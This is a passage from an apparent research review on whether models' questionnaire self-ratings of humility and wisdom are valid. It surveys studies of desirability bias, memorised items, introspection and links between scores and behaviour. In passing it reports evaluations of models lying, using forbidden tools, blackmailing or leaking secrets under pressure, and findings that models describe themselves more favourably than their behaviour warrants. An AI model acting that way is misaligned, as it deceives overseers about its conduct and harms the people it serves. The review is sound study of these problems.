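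The published counts don't support this. For the "disagree" version, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral prompt. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the opposite of "void". Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions with each other is simpler. A consistent respondent says "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so half of its answers are "yes". In English, the share of "yes" was between 60 and 65 percent for four models and 49 percent for GPT-4o. In Polish, it was above half for all five, with GPT-4o at 66 percent. Most of these models therefore leaned towards "yes", although trouble with the word "disagree" could produce the same result. Because the questions were about documents, not the models, the results show little about how strong the tendency would be on a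 humility scale, but they do show that it can depend on the language.

### Answers that move towards the admirable

The best-known evidence on desirability is an experiment by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models that are now obsolete, in batches of different sizes, and started a new conversation for each batch. A model that received twenty items at once would almost certainly recognize a personality test, but it had few clues if it received only one. These are the averages for GPT-4, with the change also expressed in standard deviations of human scores.

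| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on all five traits moved in the direction people prefer, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A person who moved that far would go from the middle of the population to about the top 12 percent. All eight models shifted this way. When the number of items given at a time rose from one to ten, the average shift was 1.06 for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for Llama 2. Within each company's models, the larger or newer ones shifted more.

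Salecha and colleagues think the models recognised the test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for PaLM 2 and 45 percent for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey moved its answers about as much as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item. This is stronger evidence that the models recognised the test than the effect of batch size, because seeing more items at once also lets a model make its answers consistent with each other.

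The shift remained about the same when the researchers paraphrased the items, randomized their order or varied the temperature between 0 and 1.2. Only the direction of the wording made much difference. The shift was 1.15 standard deviations when every item was worded in the ordinary direction and 0.54 when every item was reversed. If the effects of desirability and agreement add up, agreement raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount, so their average, about 0.85, is the effect of desirability. This estimate is rough because many reversed items contained a negation and the models may have understood them less well.

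*PNAS Nexus* published the study in December 2024, and later papers on simulated survey respondents cite it, including *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) and *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest check is the self-efficacy study by Jackson and colleagues, in which three newer models gave similar ratings whether they saw ten items together or separately. Belief in one's own abilities is also desirable, so one might have expected the ratings to shift when the items appeared together. But even a single self-efficacy item makes it fairly obvious what the test is about, so the answers may already have shifted when the items appeared separately.

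Salecha and colleagues expect the bias to be weaker for traits that are less prominent in training data or less open to praise and blame. Humility and wisdom scales are less well known than Big Five scales, but the traits they measure are at least as open to praise. A model also doesn't need to be familiar with a particular scale to identify what it measures. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that large models such as GPT-OSS-120B could identify almost perfectly which Big Five trait an item measures, but were far worse at identifying the value behind a response to a concrete scenario.

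### One component across 45 questionnaires

Flattery and agreement may both belong to a broader habit. In the first version of *The Pinocchio Dimension*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 45 questionnaires. For each questionnaire, they found the main pattern in which the models' answers differed and gave each model a score on it. They then looked for the combination of these 45 scores along which the models differed most. This component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance, and the next for 12.0 percent.

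They interpret the component as the degree to which a model presents itself as having inner experience. To test this, they compared the neutral prompt with one that asked the model to answer as a typical human. For each item i they calculated

πᵢ = variance of the models' answers under the neutral prompt / variance when they answer as a human

A high π means that models disagree about themselves but agree about people. The value was 13.3 for a HEXACO item about almost feeling the pain of an unhappy friend and 13.5 for an item about picturing a remembered scene with one's eyes closed. Both items describe an inner life, which fits the interpretation. But two of the five highest values belonged to Big Five items about being curious and about working until a task is finished, which describe an admirable assistant more than an inner life.

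The connection with desirability is more direct for another questionnaire in the set, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which was designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably. Models' scores on it correlated .91 with the component, almost as strongly as their HEXACO scores did (.93). Two scores that are this close to a third can't be far from each other. Their correlation must be at least

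.93 × .91 − √[(1 − .93²)(1 − .91²)] = .69

The main difference between models on HEXACO is therefore largely the same as the main difference between them on a test for flattering answers. This doesn't mean that models with high HEXACO scores flatter themselves more, because the scores are based on the main pattern in the answers, whose sign is arbitrary, rather than on the published scoring keys. The correlation may also be weak evidence about Honesty-Humility in particular, since only 16 of the 100 HEXACO items concern that trait.

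The set has no humility or wisdom scale. The closest is probably the Need for Closure Scale, which measures the desire for firm answers and dislike of ambiguity. It is unknown whether scores on a humility scale would follow the component as closely as the HEXACO scores did. Leary's items about beliefs refer less to felt experience than most of the items that follow the component, but agreeing with them is no less desirable.

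A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may also be part of the component. Models that scored high on the component gave higher ratings to "When I'm upset, I have difficulty controlling my behaviours" and lower ratings to "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit". Plisiecki and colleagues interpreted items like the second as describing outward reactions instead of inner experience. But that item comes from a questionnaire whose standard scale runs from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". On that scale, a lower rating means more agreement, so these models agreed more with both statements. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because the same models also gave lower ratings to a statement about usually staying calm, from a questionnaire on which higher numbers normally mean agreement.

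### Rating a meaningless word

One of the 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, has eight items built around the meaningless word it is named after, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine invented for an unknown language. Of the 50 models in the study by Plisiecki and colleagues, 45 rated all eight items.

The models had to respond with a single integer, so they couldn't say that the statement made no sense. A person under the same instructions might also pick a number. Still, the result shows that a usable rating isn't evidence that the model had anything to report. The same applies to humility items, which models rate just as readily.

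As a control, researchers could add a few nonsense statements to a humility scale, such as "I am willing to revise my gavagai". If the models that rate these statements highly also rate the real items highly, something other than humility must be affecting both ratings, such as a tendency to choose high numbers or to agree with statements containing "willing to revise".

### Denying an inner life

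The component turned out to combine two things. In a follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) separated claims that assistants are usually allowed to make about themselves from claims they are usually trained to avoid. The permitted group includes warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning, and the restricted group includes distress, loss of control, personal flaws and ambitions such as gaining power. They compiled 24 items for each group, mostly taken or paraphrased from the earlier questionnaires, and scored agreement from 0 to 1.

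Models that avoid the restricted claims when answering for themselves can still make them when simulating a human. Among 41 models, the quarter that made the fewest such claims endorsed the distress items at .19 for themselves and at .47 when simulating a human. For the quarter that made the most, the figures were similar, at .54 and .58. The first group could evidently predict how a person would answer, but answered differently for itself.

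The researchers compared 67 open-weight models before and after post-training. Permitted claims rose in 62 of them, by .20 on average. Restricted claims hardly changed on average (+.04), because they rose in some models and fell in others, such as Qwen3.5-35B, where they dropped from .47 to .08. Larger models tended to make fewer restricted claims after post-training (r = −.42), but size made little difference before it (r = +.11). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison by size, and it needs to be repeated on new models. They also had to use a different question format for the models that hadn't been post-trained, so the before-and-after differences include any effect of the format.

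Denial of this kind is probably one reason why models score high on Honesty-Humility. A model trained to disclaim any wish for power will also reject "I want people to know that I am an important person of high status", which raises its modesty score. The same applies to the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale's items about feeling attacked.

Denying an inner life can lower or raise a model's scores on wisdom scales. A model that denies having lived through anything should disagree with Webster's "I have overcome many painful events in my life" and lose points. On the San Diego scale, the same model may agree with "I remain calm under pressure", since the models that avoided restricted claims tended to claim calm and self-control. It may also reject "I have trouble making decisions". Both answers would raise its score. A single policy about how to describe itself could therefore make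 the model look unwise on one scale and wise on another. If it also makes the permitted claims about warmth and meaning, it would do well on items about caring for others.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, counted how often 115 models denied having preferences or experience in 4,595 conversations. In each conversation, the model chose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, wrote the piece, and then answered a survey about what its thinking had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of the opening replies and denied having experience in 18.0 percent of the surveys. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5 percent in the opening replies to 85 percent in the surveys, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0 to 50 percent, while 84 of the 115 models stayed at or below 25 percent in both.

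DeTure suggests that the survey's structured format triggers the trained denial. If so, a wisdom questionnaire would produce more denial than a chat about the same topics. But the survey's questions were also about the quality of the model's thinking instead of its preferences, and the survey always came last, so the study can't separate the effects of format, topic and order.

DeTure, who wrote the paper with Claude, goes further and argues that a model trained to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report on anything else. This argument assumes that the denials are false. Choosing one writing prompt over another shows a preference in the sense of a regular pattern of choices, but not that the model enjoyed anything. If the denial is false, the model's rating on a wisdom questionnaire misdescribes it, and if the denial is true, Webster's item about painful events has no sensible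 answer.

### Possible remedies

Researchers can deal with automatic agreement fairly easily by reversing half of the items and reporting F and R separately. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier variant that leaves the statements unchanged and reverses the response scale for half of the items, but they haven't tested it.

Another option is to correct the scores statistically. In the follow-up study, the correlation between permitted and restricted claims across models fell from .36 to .03 once Plisiecki and colleagues controlled for agreement with pairs of opposite statements. A similar correction for desirability is riskier on a humility scale. If the desirability questionnaire includes a statement about admitting mistakes, subtracting its score would also remove some of the humility.

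Forced choice deals with desirability more directly. The respondent chooses between two statements that sound equally good, such as "I am willing to hear others out" and "I finish what I start", rather than rating each one. It therefore can't give itself top marks for everything, which is also the format's main weakness. If a test compares three virtues in 30 pairs, with one point for each choice, the points always add up to 30, so a model with all three virtues and a model with none can get the same results. The test may show that a model puts open-mindedness ahead of persistence, but not that it is humble, or humbler than a clinician.

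Forced choice also requires someone to decide which statements sound equally good, and people's ratings may not match what post-training has favoured in a particular model. Meyer and colleagues found that models often preferred one labelled option in two-option gambles regardless of what it offered, so each pair of statements would have to appear in both orders. Li and colleagues compared forced choice with ratings in a 2025 paper on measuring models' personality, but nobody seems to have tried forced choice with humility items.

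The best remedy for trained denial is probably to ask about observable tendencies instead of feelings. A model can answer Contreras's items, which take this approach and are roughly half reversed, without claiming any experience. The follow-up by Plisiecki and colleagues supports this approach, finding that the restriction applies to claims of experience and not to every mention of the topic. Intellectual humility is easier to ask about in this way than wisdom. The item "I change my answer when someone shows me an error" loses little of the original idea, but Webster's scale would hardly be the same without emotions or memories. Asking the model to answer as a human also avoids the denial, but the answers then describe how the model portrays people.

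### When the desirable answer is true

None of this shows that a desirable answer is false. Developers train assistants to listen, consider objections and admit mistakes. If the training works, an accurate self-description will be flattering, and a method that marks down every flattering answer will penalise models for describing themselves accurately. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4's conscientiousness score drifted between 3.25 and 4.20. The two scores can't both be accurate, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer the lower one.

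The high scores would be easier to believe if models also rejected flattering statements that are false of them. A model that has ever defended an error should disagree with "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" because of the word "always". If it agrees, it is choosing the admirable answer over the accurate one. An unflattering statement such as "I sometimes state false things with confidence" is a weaker test because, although it is true of every current model, a model might agree only because it was trained to sound modest. A better test would use statements that are true of some models and false of others, such as "I usually keep a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong", and compare each model's rating with a record of what it did.

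## Memorised questionnaires and general ideas about AI assistants as sources of answers

Comparing a model's self-rating with a record of its behaviour can show whether the rating is accurate, but not where it came from. A model that agrees with "I am open to revising my beliefs" may be repeating what published articles describe as the humble answer, describing how AI assistants usually behave, or using information about itself. In the last case, the answer is a report about that particular model.

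Nobody seems to have checked where models' answers to humility or wisdom scales come from. Researchers have studied the memorisation of questionnaires using inventories of personality, values and morality. They have studied models' self-knowledge mostly by asking them to predict their own behaviour or report on their internal states.

### Recalling items, understanding them and aiming for a score

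Contamination, the presence of a test in a model's training data, must work differently for questionnaires than for exams, because questionnaires have no right answers to memorise. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models for three abilities: recalling the items, knowing what they measure and how to score them, and choosing answers that produce a requested score. It used the 44-item Big Five Inventory, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, which measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy.

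Researchers tested recall by giving models the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and asking for the exact wording. A program then rated how close each reply was in meaning to the real item, with 1 for identical texts. Replies scored .31 on average, and a short definition of the trait scored .32, so the typical model did no better than someone who knew the trait but had never seen the questionnaire. The researchers also hid the most informative word in each item. Models filled it in correctly 39 percent of the time, though some of these words are easy to guess from the rest of the sentence.

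GPT-5 did much better. On the Big Five Inventory, its replies scored .67 and it restored 84 percent of the hidden words. It had evidently memorised many of the items, and newer models may have memorised more.

Nearly all the models could match an item to the trait it measures when given a list of traits. Their average F1 score was .94, where 1 means no errors and guessing among five traits gives .20. They were also fairly good at converting answers into points, including on reversed items. Their average error was 0.44 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would be off by 1.60. Llama 3.1 405B did worse than random on the Big Five Inventory, with an average error of 2.25. Scoring every item backwards gives an error of 2.4, so this model probably reversed the scale.

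In the last test, the researchers asked the models which response would produce a low, middle or high score. Across the four questionnaires, the models missed by an average of 0.45 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for random choices. GPT-5 made almost no errors on the Big Five Inventory.

Han and colleagues treat all of these results as evidence of contamination, but only recall requires having seen the questionnaire. Anyone who reads English can tell that agreeing with "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas" counts against humility, and can disagree with it when told to look humble. Unpublished items would have been a useful control, because a model that handled them equally well would be relying on comprehension rather than memory.

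The researchers also suggest that the Big Five and values questionnaires are more contaminated because they are better known. Average recall doesn't support this once the trait definitions are taken into account.

| Questionnaire | Citations of its main paper | Recalled items | Trait definitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | 12,560 | .36 | .32 | +.04 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | 7,087 | .37 | .41 | −.04 |
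| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 4,226 | .17 | .30 | −.13 |
| Short Dark Triad | 3,369 | .24 | .19 | +.05 |

Models may have memorised humility scales, even though these are less famous than the Big Five Inventory. The least cited questionnaire has the largest advantage over its definitions.

### What new items can fix

Researchers can make it harder for a model to repeat memorised answers by writing new items, paraphrasing old ones, or using a scale that appeared after the model's training data ended, but the subject of the items will still be apparent.

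Peereboom and colleagues used the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, which appeared in December 2021, three months after the training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended. GPT-4's near-minimum score for cruelty therefore can't have come from memorised items. GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ran to December 2023 and could have included the scale, scored about as low. Both models could tell which answers look bad. The scale also reworks dark traits that psychologists had already written about at length.

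Paraphrasing has the same limit, and it hardly reduced the shift towards admirable answers that Salecha and colleagues found. The problem is hard to avoid for intellectual humility, since the trait is as obvious in "Some of the things I believe could be mistaken" as in the published item. A paraphrase obscure enough to hide the trait would probably not measure it.

New items are still useful as a comparison. If a model scores as humbler on the published items than on new ones that people answer the same way, memorised wording may explain the difference. If the scores are equal, memorised wording probably doesn't explain them, but knowledge of the trait could.

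Items with a surprising scoring key would be a better test of whether a model has memorised a questionnaire. Few people would guess that Webster's item about ethnic foods measures wisdom, so if a model is given only that item and identifies its source as a wisdom scale, the scale was probably in its training data.

People have to understand a questionnaire item before they can rate it, so understanding an item is not a defect in itself. They can then compare the item with what they remember of their own behaviour, but it is much less clear what a model can compare it with.

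### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether a model's description of its own behaviour is really about that model. They used nine models, which gave 12 entries because three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were each tested with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. The other six were smaller models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

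Nine evaluations supplied the behaviour to predict:

- abandoning a correct answer when the user insists on another
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- lying under pressure
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a persistent customer
- passing such a customer on to a human
- favouring some applicants over others by age, sex or race
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die when the model's goals are threatened
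- answering exam questions correctly, as a comparison without any moral side.

None of these is a humility test, though the one about abandoning correct answers comes close.

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the one on abandoned answers, each condition was an exam subject, such as law or physics, and the researchers measured how often the model gave in for each subject. They then described the situation to the model and asked in how many cases out of 100 it would give in. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model that predicted the same rate for every subject scored zero.

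Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't produce a correlation of 1, because the measured rates contain chance error. Suppose a model gives in 20 percent of the time on average, and its true rates for different subjects have a standard deviation of .10. With 20 questions per subject, chance adds an error with a standard deviation of √(.2 × .8 / 20), or .089. Real differences between subjects then account for .10² / (.10² + .089²), or .56, of the variation in the measured rates. The highest possible correlation is the square root of that, .75, which Blandfort and Pawar call the noise ceiling. They estimated it for each combination of model and evaluation, and dropped those below about .71, because chance then accounts for more than half of the variation.

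They also checked whether there was anything specific to each model to know. If r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share is

1 − (r / c)²

This was only about 4 percent for exam knowledge, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects, but about 97 percent for breaking the airline's rules. A model that fails to predict its own rule-breaking therefore misses a lot that it could in principle predict.

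To test whether the answers were about the model itself, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well the average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour. These are the average correlations with that behaviour.

| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
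|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +.04 | +.16 | +.10 |
| The exact test items | +.24 | +.28 | +.35 |

When models saw only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost worthless. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked just as well. The difference between +.24 and +.28 isn't significant (95 percent interval −.10 to +.03). Even when models saw the items, their predictions about themselves typically reached only 27 percent of the noise ceiling.

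The +.35 in the last column is less damaging than it looks, because averaging several models' answers removes some of the noise. A fairer test is to compare each model's answers with every model's behaviour. With the items in view, a model's answers correlated +.27 with its own behaviour and +.25 with another model's. The gap should have been much larger if the answers had been mainly about the model itself. The answers did predict a little of the model's own behaviour beyond what other models' behaviour could predict (a partial correlation of +.12), but that may only mean that the model had read the items carefully.

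Blandfort and Pawar chose the best wording of each question on one part of the data and wrote down their predictions before scoring the rest. Three of their 13 predictions failed, but the one about AI agents in general held up. Larger models' direct self-reports were about as accurate as smaller models' (a difference of +.02), though the interval, from −.12 to +.17, does not rule out a modest improvement.

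The one clear effect of first-person wording was to make models' predictions more favourable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points when they worked from a description and 9 points when they saw the items. On exam questions, where a high rate is good, their predictions from a description were 7 points higher for themselves. This is the same social desirability bias seen in ratings, now in forecasts of behaviour. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons.

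The two questions may also invite different kinds of answer. "Would you do this?" invites a statement of policy, such as "I would not", while a question about a typical assistant invites an estimate. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of first-person answers to a description were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject of the question changed. When the researchers also rewrote the description in the third person, the self and general questions predicted behaviour about equally well (+.07 and +.06). Humility items are also worded like policies, so a model that agrees with "I am willing to hear others out" may be stating what an assistant ought to do without estimating how often it does it.

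The study's correlations show whether a model can predict in which situations it behaves worse, but humility scales compare respondents by their overall level, which the correlations don't measure. Blandfort and Pawar argue that this level is also generic, because the average error of models' predictions about themselves almost equals the average error when each prediction is replaced by the other models' average. But these averages would agree whatever the models predicted. If three models predict 10, 20 and 60 percent, their average is 30. Replacing each prediction with the average of the other two gives 40, 35 and 15, which also average 30.

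Models that admit to giving in more often may actually do so. Their answers about the forbidden tools can't show a similar link, because every model flatly denied that it would use them.

### Some access to internal states

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for a person's special way of knowing their own mental states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can notice your own hunger without observing your behaviour, but other people have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a similar test for models in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about an internal state than an outsider could get using the same amount of computation or less.

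Some apparent successes fail this test. A model that has just written a plain factual sentence may correctly report that its sampling temperature is low, but anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder's group in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The same overview cites a negative result on grammar, where models' judgments of sentences matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

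The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20 percent of the time at the best settings, and Lindsey stresses that they usually failed. They sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own words.

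The signal may contain little detail. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of coherent replies, but it named the right concept no more than 14 percent of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". It never reported an injection in 30 runs without one, so it did detect something, but at one setting it also said in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

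Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the detection is specific to injections. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open-weight models often misclassified these as injections. The models may have detected something unusual without distinguishing whether the prompt or an injection caused it.

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) is the study closest to a questionnaire. After each turn of 40 everyday conversations, a model rated from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. Martorell measured the corresponding states with probes, which are directions in the model's activations that separate, for example, happy text from sad text. The most likely digit hardly varied, but in a small Llama model, the average of the digits weighted by their probabilities correlated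 .40 to .76 with the probe's reading taken before the question. Shifting the activations along the same direction also moved the ratings as expected, so the link was partly causal.

A rewritten version of Martorell's paper, with Bianchi as co-author, reaches a much less optimistic conclusion. Where the link was significant, the probe's reading from before the question explained 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings, while the reading from after it explained 13.6 percent. Asking the question changed the state it was meant to measure. The four ratings also tended to rise and fall together (an average correlation of .23), although the four states before the question were slightly negatively correlated (−.10). A model's rating of its own state was almost as closely related to its rating of the user's state as to its rating of "the assistant".

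These models had at most 27 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. But the general tendency that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires could also explain why the ratings move together although the measured states don't. A humility rating could depend on a model's internal state in this loose sense and still be weak evidence of humility.

### The self-knowledge that a humility scale needs

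A humility item is about a tendency across many situations. Even if a model could report exactly how confident it is at this moment, that ability would not let it report how often it corrects itself when someone shows it an error. People estimate this from memories of past disagreements, with the distortions that Anna and Ben illustrated. A model that keeps no record of earlier conversations must either have learned about its tendencies during training or infer them from general ideas about AI assistants.

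Blandfort and Pawar found that a model can get better at predicting its next reply while hardly improving at describing its general behaviour. They trained models to predict features of their next reply to a prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B improved from 46 to 74 percent correct on new types of prompt, but its direct self-reports on the researchers' own evaluations hardly changed, from +.18 to +.19. The researchers suggest an explanation, which they haven't tested. A model's activations may already contain information about its next reply, which training can teach it to report. But no single run through the network may represent how often the model does something across situations, because that rate exists only as a tendency in the weights.

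Training on the rates themselves was more successful. Four models learned to predict how strongly they leaned towards "yes" on different topics, and they also improved on topics they hadn't trained on. However, the gains didn't carry over consistently to other evaluations, and the training changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Qwen2.5 72B then described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour (correlations of .95 and .85). Llama described its new behaviour better (.93, compared with .74 for the old), so a model's description of itself can sometimes follow a change in its behaviour.

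The most encouraging results for a humility scale come from models that researchers had trained to have a particular tendency. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Betley's group, in which models trained to make risky decisions described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett's group, in which models learned to give certain features more weight in their decisions and could report the weights accurately. Plunkett's group caution that the models may have been using stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their decisions as they made them. Stored knowledge would be enough for a humility scale, because people don't observe themselves being humble while they fill in a questionnaire either.

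In both cases, however, the tendency came from special training. Nobody knows whether a model can describe the habits it picked up in ordinary post-training as accurately, since those habits mix with everything in its training text about AI assistants.

A researcher could test this for humility by training two copies of one model, one to revise wrong answers when it sees good evidence and the other to defend them. The training examples should never mention humility or open-mindedness. If the first copy then scores higher on a humility scale, the scale has detected a real difference in behaviour. Both copies should also rate AI assistants in general. If those ratings differ as much as the humility scores, the training has changed the models' idea of assistants, and the scores aren't specific to the model.

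A developer could also give a model a record of its own past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar tried a version of this by showing models their measured rates on some conditions and asking them to predict the others. The predictions correlated +.19 with behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records about the other models correlated +.28. Such a record can make a model's self-description more accurate without any introspection, but a researcher who has the record can read it directly instead of asking the model for a rating.

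## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

To find out how often a model corrects itself, a researcher has to write test conversations, run each one many times and get someone to judge the replies. A model can answer a 22-item questionnaire in minutes, so the questionnaire saves work if the researcher can use its score to estimate what those tests would have shown. Psychologists call this criterion validity and usually express it as the correlation between the score and a criterion, such as rated behaviour.

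If questionnaire scores predicted how models behave, that would outweigh much of the evidence against the questionnaires, because the scores would help anyone choosing between models, regardless of what produced the answers.

Very few studies have tested whether scores on a humility scale predict what models do. Wodziński and colleagues found no link between humility scores and models' decisions, but with only seven models they had little chance of detecting one. The larger studies used the Big Five, questionnaires on traits such as empathy and impulsiveness, a scale written for language models, or questions about a single task.

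### Big Five scores and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 models after post-training. (This is a different team from the Han and colleagues who studied memorised questionnaires.) The models ranged from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all are now out of date. They answered a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation, and did four tasks adapted from psychology:

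- choosing how many of 32 cards to turn over when some win points and others lose them (risk-taking)
- matching names from different social groups with words such as "good" and "bad" (implicit bias)
- answering factual questions with a confidence rating, then rating their confidence again on review (honesty)
- answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user has disagreed (sycophancy).

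Each model did everything 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures with three repeats of each combination.

The questionnaire scores looked sound. They varied about 40 percent less in models with post-training than in models without it, and they were related to self-regulation much as they are in people. But they predicted little about how the models behaved on the tasks. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction known from research on people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

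The larger models did somewhat better. The links between questionnaire scores and behavior were in the same direction as in humans 64 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3-235B. Only Qwen3-235B's result was clearly above chance.

Traits and behaviour are only weakly linked in people too, but a weak link doesn't explain a result this close to 50 percent. If a trait and a task correlated at only .20, the correlation in a sample of 27 runs would still have the right sign about 84 percent of the time.

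A better objection is that repeated runs of one model are the wrong way to test for links between questionnaire scores and behavior. Han and colleagues gave the questionnaire and the tasks in separate conversations that shared only their settings. If GPT-4o rates itself a little more agreeable in one conversation, that difference doesn't carry over to the conversation with the moral dilemmas. GPT-4o could still be both more agreeable and more sycophantic than Llama in general. The single-model results are therefore less damaging to the questionnaires than they seem, because they show only that small fluctuations in self-description don't predict behavior on the tasks.

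The team's second experiment avoids this problem by deliberately creating large differences. Telling the models to be agreeable changed their self-ratings so much that one could infer the instruction from the ratings. A rise of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by at least 37. The same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by between 0.95 and 1.4, depending on the instruction's wording. Telling the models to show self-control likewise raised their self-rated self-control but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

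Even so, a model could be agreeable without being sycophantic. It could be warm and polite to the user and still keep its answer to the dilemma. To show that a model's behavior contradicts its self-rating, a researcher needs a task that tests the same thing as the statement the model rated.

### Scenarios written from the questionnaire items

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built such a test, called STAR, in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They collected 260 statements from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. None of these questionnaires measures humility, but some empathy statements are about considering several perspectives, and some assertiveness statements are about admitting fault.

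The researchers reworded 155 of the statements as advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes when upset became a recommendation to do so. The other statements, such as one about sweating when anxious, could not be reworded as advice. For each reworded statement, a language model wrote 16 scenarios, each a short request for help with a dilemma in which one option followed the advice and the other went against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 remained after the check. To test the checkers, the researchers secretly paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 percent. The scenarios therefore seem to test what the statements describe.

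Ten people chose the better option in each scenario, and 25 models gave their advice 20 times. The researchers compared this advice with the models' ratings of the statements, using only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. In scenarios with more agreement, a model might depart from its stated view because the situation clearly called for it.

Every model rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results may still be consistent, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't necessarily correspond to choosing the impulsive option in half of the scenarios. Someone can agree that people should think before they act and still recommend delay in fewer than half of a set of scenarios written so that delay has drawbacks. The people in the study chose between the options but didn't rate the statements,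 so nobody knows whether they would have been more consistent than the models.

The ranking of the models is better evidence because it doesn't depend on either scale's midpoint. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within single models, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with following it more often, and for several traits it tended to go with following it less often. Taubenfeld and colleagues graph these relationships but report no correlations, so it is hard to say how weak the relationships are.

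STAR's response format would be a problem in a test of humility. The prompt required models to recommend exactly one option in at most two sentences. Without this rule, most models often said that both options were reasonable. That may well be the humble answer when people disagree about a dilemma and the user has given only four sentences of background, but the format doesn't allow it.

### A scale about assistant behaviour

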